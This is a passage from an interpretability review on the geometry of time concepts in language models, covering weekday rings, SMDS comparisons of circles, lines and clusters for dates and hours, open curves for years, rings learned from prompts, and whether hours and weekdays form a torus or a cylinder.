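The evidence for seven discrete states is also incomplete. Part of the staircase comes from the weekday names, because steering around the ring strongly changes their scores even when the model is very unlikely to output them. When Gupta and colleagues removed these names from the output, the overall effect shrank substantially, though seven peaks remained. The tokens with the most regular sevenfold pattern were not weekday names, so the names amplify the pattern but do not fully explain it.

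It is also uncertain what low sensitivity means. Earlier studies found that natural activations tend to lie in insensitive regions, but that does not show that every insensitive region contains natural activations. The spokes are a reason for doubt because they extend well beyond the ring, to points that presumably seldom occur in practice.

The curve could also be in the wrong place between the days. Gupta and colleagues took the spline from the earlier work, and it is only one of many smooth curves that pass through the seven points. If the model had a meaningful path from Monday to Tuesday that bulged away from the spline, the spline would still cross a sensitive region. They accept this, and reply that it would be a problem for anyone who interprets such curves. The tests on clock times, uncertainty and web text do not depend on the spline in the same way, so they are stronger evidence.

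Neither of the earlier groups appears to have published a reply. Gupta and colleagues do thank Josh Engels and Eric Michaud, the first two names on the original weekday study, and Thomas Fel, a co-author of the steering study, for comments on a draft.

Weekdays may be a poor test of whether models use continuous curves, since people rarely need a value between Monday and Tuesday. Temperature and colour are better candidates because intermediate values are common in text. Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B between such values at layer 19, moving in small increments from the average activation for one range of temperatures or hues to the next. Measuring sensitivity along those paths would show whether the staircase is specific to concepts with a few fixed names. If temperature also produced a staircase, the pattern would look more like a general effect of passing through many layers,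 and it would be weaker evidence that weekdays in particular are discrete.

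## Hours, years and the question of tori

Weekdays and months are short cycles whose values have fixed names. Clock times also repeat, but people usually write them as numbers. Years do not repeat, yet Engels and colleagues found a ring of twentieth-century years in GPT-2, along with rings for weekdays and months. To tell which concepts form rings, researchers need to compare how well a ring and other shapes fit the same activations.

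### Comparing candidate shapes

In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2026), Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues made this comparison for several concepts of time. Their method, SMDS, has four steps.

1. Give each activation a label between 0 and 1. For dates, 1 January is 0 and 31 December is 1.
2. Choose a candidate shape, which determines how far apart any two labels should be.
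3. Calculate coordinates that have those distances, and fit a linear map from the activations to the coordinates.
4. Apply the map to activations left out of the fit, and compare the resulting distances D with the ideal distances d:

S = Σ (D − d)² / Σ d².

The table shows four of the seven candidate shapes, where δ is the difference between two labels. The other three are logarithmic versions of the line and semicircle, and a circle with distances measured in steps around it.

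| Shape | Ideal distance | 1 January to 31 December | 1 January to 2 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Circle | 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)) | 0 | 2 |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Clusters | 0 for the same label, 1 otherwise | 1 | 1 |

When the candidate shape is a circle, SMDS is essentially a circular probe, with the advantage that it scores every shape on the same scale. Each fit used at most 500 activations, far fewer than the 3,072 dimensions of each activation in Llama-3.2-3B, so it could easily overfit. Scoring the fit on held-out activations guards against this.

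The paper reports −log S, where higher is better. Points scattered at random around a circle would score about 0.97, so zero is the wrong baseline for a circle. With the dates shuffled, the circle scored between 0.81 and 1.00 in three models.

### Which concepts form circles

Tiblias and colleagues tested eight models with 2 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each prompt described three people with statements such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January" and ended with a question about them.

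| Concept | Best shape | Models | Score for that shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in the year | Circle | 7 of 8 | 2.48–3.27 |
| Clock times | Circle | 7 of 8 | 1.14–1.51 |
| Events of the 20th century | Semicircle | 6 of 8 | 1.76–2.64 |
| Durations | Logarithmic line | 8 of 8 | 2.72–3.39 |
| How often something happens | Logarithmic line | 8 of 8 | 3.44–3.93 |

The exception for dates fit the other kind of circle better. The two exceptions for events matter little because those models answered only 1% of the event questions correctly. Llama-3.1-70B matched the smaller models on all five concepts. There is little other evidence about calendar rings from models above 10 billion parameters.

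On the logarithmic line, a day and a week are about as far apart as a month and half a year. The researchers caution that this result may be an artefact of their prompts, because they chose durations and frequencies spaced roughly logarithmically.

The scores of competing shapes were often close, and the researchers needed 500 rounds of resampling to separate them. SMDS also looks for the part of the activation that best matches a given shape, however small that part is. A model could represent dates on a circle in some directions and on a line in others, and the researchers allow that several shapes may coexist.

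The paper attributes the circle of dates to the model's need to account for the year repeating. But completing "The first person that took a bus was" requires only a line from January to December. The circle seems more likely to come from the statistics of text, as the month ring does, and to appear whether or not the question needs it.

### How the question changes the shape

To see whether the shape depends on the task, the researchers gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct the same kind of birthday prompt with three different endings: "The oldest is", "The only one born in summer is" and "The only one born in a cold month is". The activations at the date formed a circle. At the last token, they formed a circle for the first ending but separate clusters for the other two.

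The model clearly groups dates by season when the question is about seasons. The evidence that these groups form clusters rather than a line or a ring is weaker. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, clusters scored 6.42 on the season task, compared with 6.29 for a semicircle, 6.13 for a line and 5.98 for a circle. A linear map can arrange four tight groups in almost any pattern, so all of these shapes fit well. With only two groups, warm and cold, SMDS could not reliably distinguish the shapes.

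The season analysis also used the four seasons as labels instead of the dates, so the calendar ring could still exist at the last token in other directions.

To test whether the model uses these parts of its activations, the researchers added random noise to the activation at the date token in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Noise in two dimensions found by SMDS lowered accuracy, while noise in a random subspace had no detectable effect unless the subspace had at least 100 dimensions. This is good evidence that the model uses the date information in those two dimensions, but not that the circular arrangement matters, because noise would also scramble dates arranged along a line.

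They also argue that models with cleaner shapes answer more accurately. Among the three Llama models that beat chance, the correlation between score and accuracy was 0.51. Much of this correlation may come from differences between tasks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 6.7 and got 69% right when sorting clock times into parts of the day, but scored 1.3 and got 12% right when comparing the times themselves. Clusters get higher scores than circles and sorting is an easier task, so score and accuracy would correlate even if a cleaner shape did not help. Across the three models in the main analysis, Tiblias and colleagues found no significant correlation.

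### Do hours form a ring?

A ring would be more useful for clock times than for dates, because the questions about clock times cross midnight. In one prompt, Steve watched a movie at 23:15, April at 11:45 and Charlie at 7:15, and the text continued "It is now 2:58. The last person who watched a movie is". On a line from 0:00 to 23:59, Charlie's time is closest to 2:58, but the answer is Steve.

The circle fit clock times best of the seven shapes, and it ranked first in all seven models included in the resampling. Its fit was still poor, with scores of 1.14 to 1.51, not far above the 0.97 expected from random points on a circle.

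The choice of token may be part of the reason. Tiblias and colleagues found a clear circle at the end of the time expression, but no organised shape at the end of the prompt or at the answer. They suspect the current time and the times of the three activities interfere with one another because they all have the same format.

There is also no good evidence that the models use this circle. Noise at the time expression affected the clock task less than any other task, even when the researchers added it to the whole activation. They point out that "19:37" consists of separate tokens for the hour, the colon and the minutes, and that they added noise only to the minutes. The model could still read the hour, which is usually enough to answer the question.

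Hours probably form a rough ring in several small models, but the evidence is much weaker than for weekdays and months. Llama-3.1-8B's calculations with hours do not strengthen that evidence, because the model adds hours on decimal circles.

### Why years look circular

Karkada and colleagues extend their explanation of the month ring to sequences with two ends, such as years. For years, each component has a higher frequency and a smaller size than the one before, and together the components trace an open curve. They do not form a circle because years lack the matching pairs of waves that place the months on one.

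The curve bends because the co-occurrence statistic levels off as years get further apart. Texts that mention 1900 are more likely to mention 1910 than 1950, but they are about equally likely to mention 1950 and 2000. On a straight line, 2000 would be twice as far from 1900 as 1950 is.

Suppose, for example, that the statistic for two years is exp(−gap/25), so it falls to 37% of its value with every additional 25 years between them. The table gives the resulting distances in the first two components alone and in all components.

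| Pair of years | First two components | All components |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 and 1925 | 0.39 | 1.12 |
| 1900 and 1950 | 1.04 | 1.32 |
| 1925 and 1975 | 1.09 | 1.32 |
| 1900 and 2000 | 0.90 | 1.40 |

In a flat plot of the first two components, 1900 is closer to 2000 than 1925 is to 1975, so the century looks like a ring with a gap. With all the components included, 1900 and 2000 are the most distant pair. The years in GPT-2 therefore probably look circular because the plot leaves out the other components. In a true ring, the first and last values would be neighbours in those components too.

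Other results fit this explanation. Tiblias and colleagues say that the years in earlier researchers' plots form a U shape. Their own prompts named events instead of years, such as "Emma was born on the day Pius X became Pope", and the results favoured a semicircle, whose two ends are as far apart as possible.

Even a closed curve does not prove that a concept is cyclic. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* describes a small network that predicts video of a car in a valley. The activations for the car's position form a closed curve, although the wall at one end and the goal near the other are far apart. Both places look distinctive, and the network gives them similar activations.

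Open curves seem to be common for ordered quantities. In the same study, ages and letters of the alphabet formed open curves in Llama-3.1-8B. For ages, straight-line distances between activations had a correlation of only 0.36 with distances along the curve of the model's outputs. Distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.999, so the activation curve must bend a great deal.

Gurnee and others (2025) found open, rippled curves for the number of characters already on a line, which a model must track to wrap text at a fixed width. The count restarts with each line, but a nearly full line is not usefully similar to an empty one, so there is no reason to join the ends of the curve into a ring. According to Karkada and colleagues, models use such curves to compute increases and decreases.

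Like the short periods in number codes, the ripples make neighbouring positions easier to tell apart. Karkada and colleagues found that a linear probe on word embeddings recovered the year more precisely with each faster wave they added.

### Rings learned from a prompt

A model can also form a ring that its training text never contained. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" on an imaginary ring and gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of pairs of neighbouring words. With enough pairs, the average activations for the words formed a ring in the new order. At layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were still fairly close together, as their meanings would suggest. By layer 26 they were on nearly opposite sides, matching their positions on the imaginary ring.

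The researchers measured this change with the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ A_ij · ‖h_i − h_j‖²,

where h_i is the average activation for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy falls as neighbours move closer together. It would be zero if all the words had the same activation, but the model has to keep them distinct. The researchers proved that, under conditions that rule out this kind of collapse, the first two principal components of a minimum-energy arrangement show a ring as a circle. The energy reached its lowest value shortly before the model began to predict valid neighbours much more accurately.

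They then repeated the experiment with the seven days of the week in a scrambled order. At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the calendar ring, and a ring for the scrambled order appeared in the third and fourth. Given enough pairs in the prompt, the model's predictions followed the scrambled order, even though the calendar ring remained more prominent.

The calendar ring already has ripples, which may complicate the result. The waves that repeat twice a week place the days in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. If the scrambled order had been this one, the "new" ring could have existed before the prompt. A random order is unlikely to match a ripple by coincidence, since only two of the 23 orders that keep all calendar neighbours apart match one exactly. Plotting the same components without the list of pairs would rule out a coincidence.

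A model may have such a ring without being able to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) compares two ways of presenting a similar task. The words' activations took on the new arrangement about equally well in both, but prediction accuracy differed. The paper concludes that representations learned this way are "largely inert". A model that follows a new order of weekdays might therefore rely on something other than the new ring.

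### Two cycles at once

The scrambled weekdays give one set of words two rings, but each day has a fixed place on both. A torus, the surface of a doughnut, requires two cycles that vary independently. An hour h from 0 to 23 and a weekday k from 0 to 6 would form a torus with the coordinates

(cos 2πh/24, sin 2πh/24, cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7).

To show that a model represents hours and weekdays as a torus, researchers would have to find a ring for each at the same token, in separate planes, with all 168 combinations of hour and day occupied. A ring of hours at one token and a ring of days at another would be two separate circles. The two angles would also have to vary independently. If the weekday angle advanced smoothly through the week, it would determine the hour, and the activations would trace a single line winding around the torus instead of covering it.

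Number codes lie on tori in a weaker sense than codes for hour and weekday, which are two separate quantities. A number represented at periods 10 and 100 has two angles, which together specify a point on a torus. But both angles describe the same number at different levels of precision, so only 100 of the 1,000 possible combinations of positions ever occur.

A calendar question comes closer to producing a torus because it contains two independent numbers. Just before Llama-3.1-8B adds six months to August, it represents both 8 and 6 at the last token, and researchers can change one while leaving the other nearly intact. If the period-10 circles for the two numbers lie in separate planes, together they form a torus, and the questions would cover most of it. The torus is an inference from the addition experiments, which did not look for tori.

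No known study reports a torus made from two calendar concepts in a language model, though one may well exist. The best available evidence on hours and weekdays suggests a cylinder, with weekdays around the ring and clock time along the straight axis. Gupta and colleagues found clock time mostly in the first principal component and the weekday ring in the next two, almost at right angles to the first.

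Three components alone cannot distinguish a torus from a cylinder, because a torus of this kind needs four dimensions and would look exactly like a cylinder if one of the two hour dimensions were left out. The order of the components is more informative. If the hours formed an even circle, both of its dimensions would have the same variance and so rank above the weekday ring, but only one does. At most, then, the hours form a flattened loop, which would also be compatible with the rough circle that Tiblias and colleagues found at the time expression. A cylinder is therefore more likely, but this is an inference from the ranking, not a direct test of whether the hours close into a loop.

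Researchers who combined two concepts in one analysis have not tested a torus either. Tiblias and colleagues studied events with a starting date and a duration, and found a two-dimensional sheet with one direction for each. They could test only a flat sheet, because the line was the only shape in their method that accepted two labels at once. A cylinder would have been the natural candidate, with the date running around it and the duration along its length. For cities, they compared a flat map, a cylinder and a sphere. The sphere fitted best in all three models, although the scores were close.

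Llama can form a roughly cylindrical representation when a prompt supplies the structure. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 9-by-9 cylinder and gave the model a random walk over it. They fitted one surface to the model's activations and another to its outputs. Distances along the two surfaces had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.81 for straight-line distances. On a flat 5-by-5 grid, they could also steer the model's predictions in one direction with little effect on the other. Joining the cylinder's two remaining edges would turn it into a torus, and Park and colleagues' energy measure suggests that the model would need four components to represent it.

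A simpler test for hours and weekdays would be to check whether late hours are close to early hours of the same day. On a torus whose hour circle has a radius of 1, Monday at 1:00 would be only 0.52 from Monday at 23:00 but 2 from Monday at 13:00. On a cylinder with a straight hour axis, 23:00 would be almost twice as far from 1:00 as 13:00 is.
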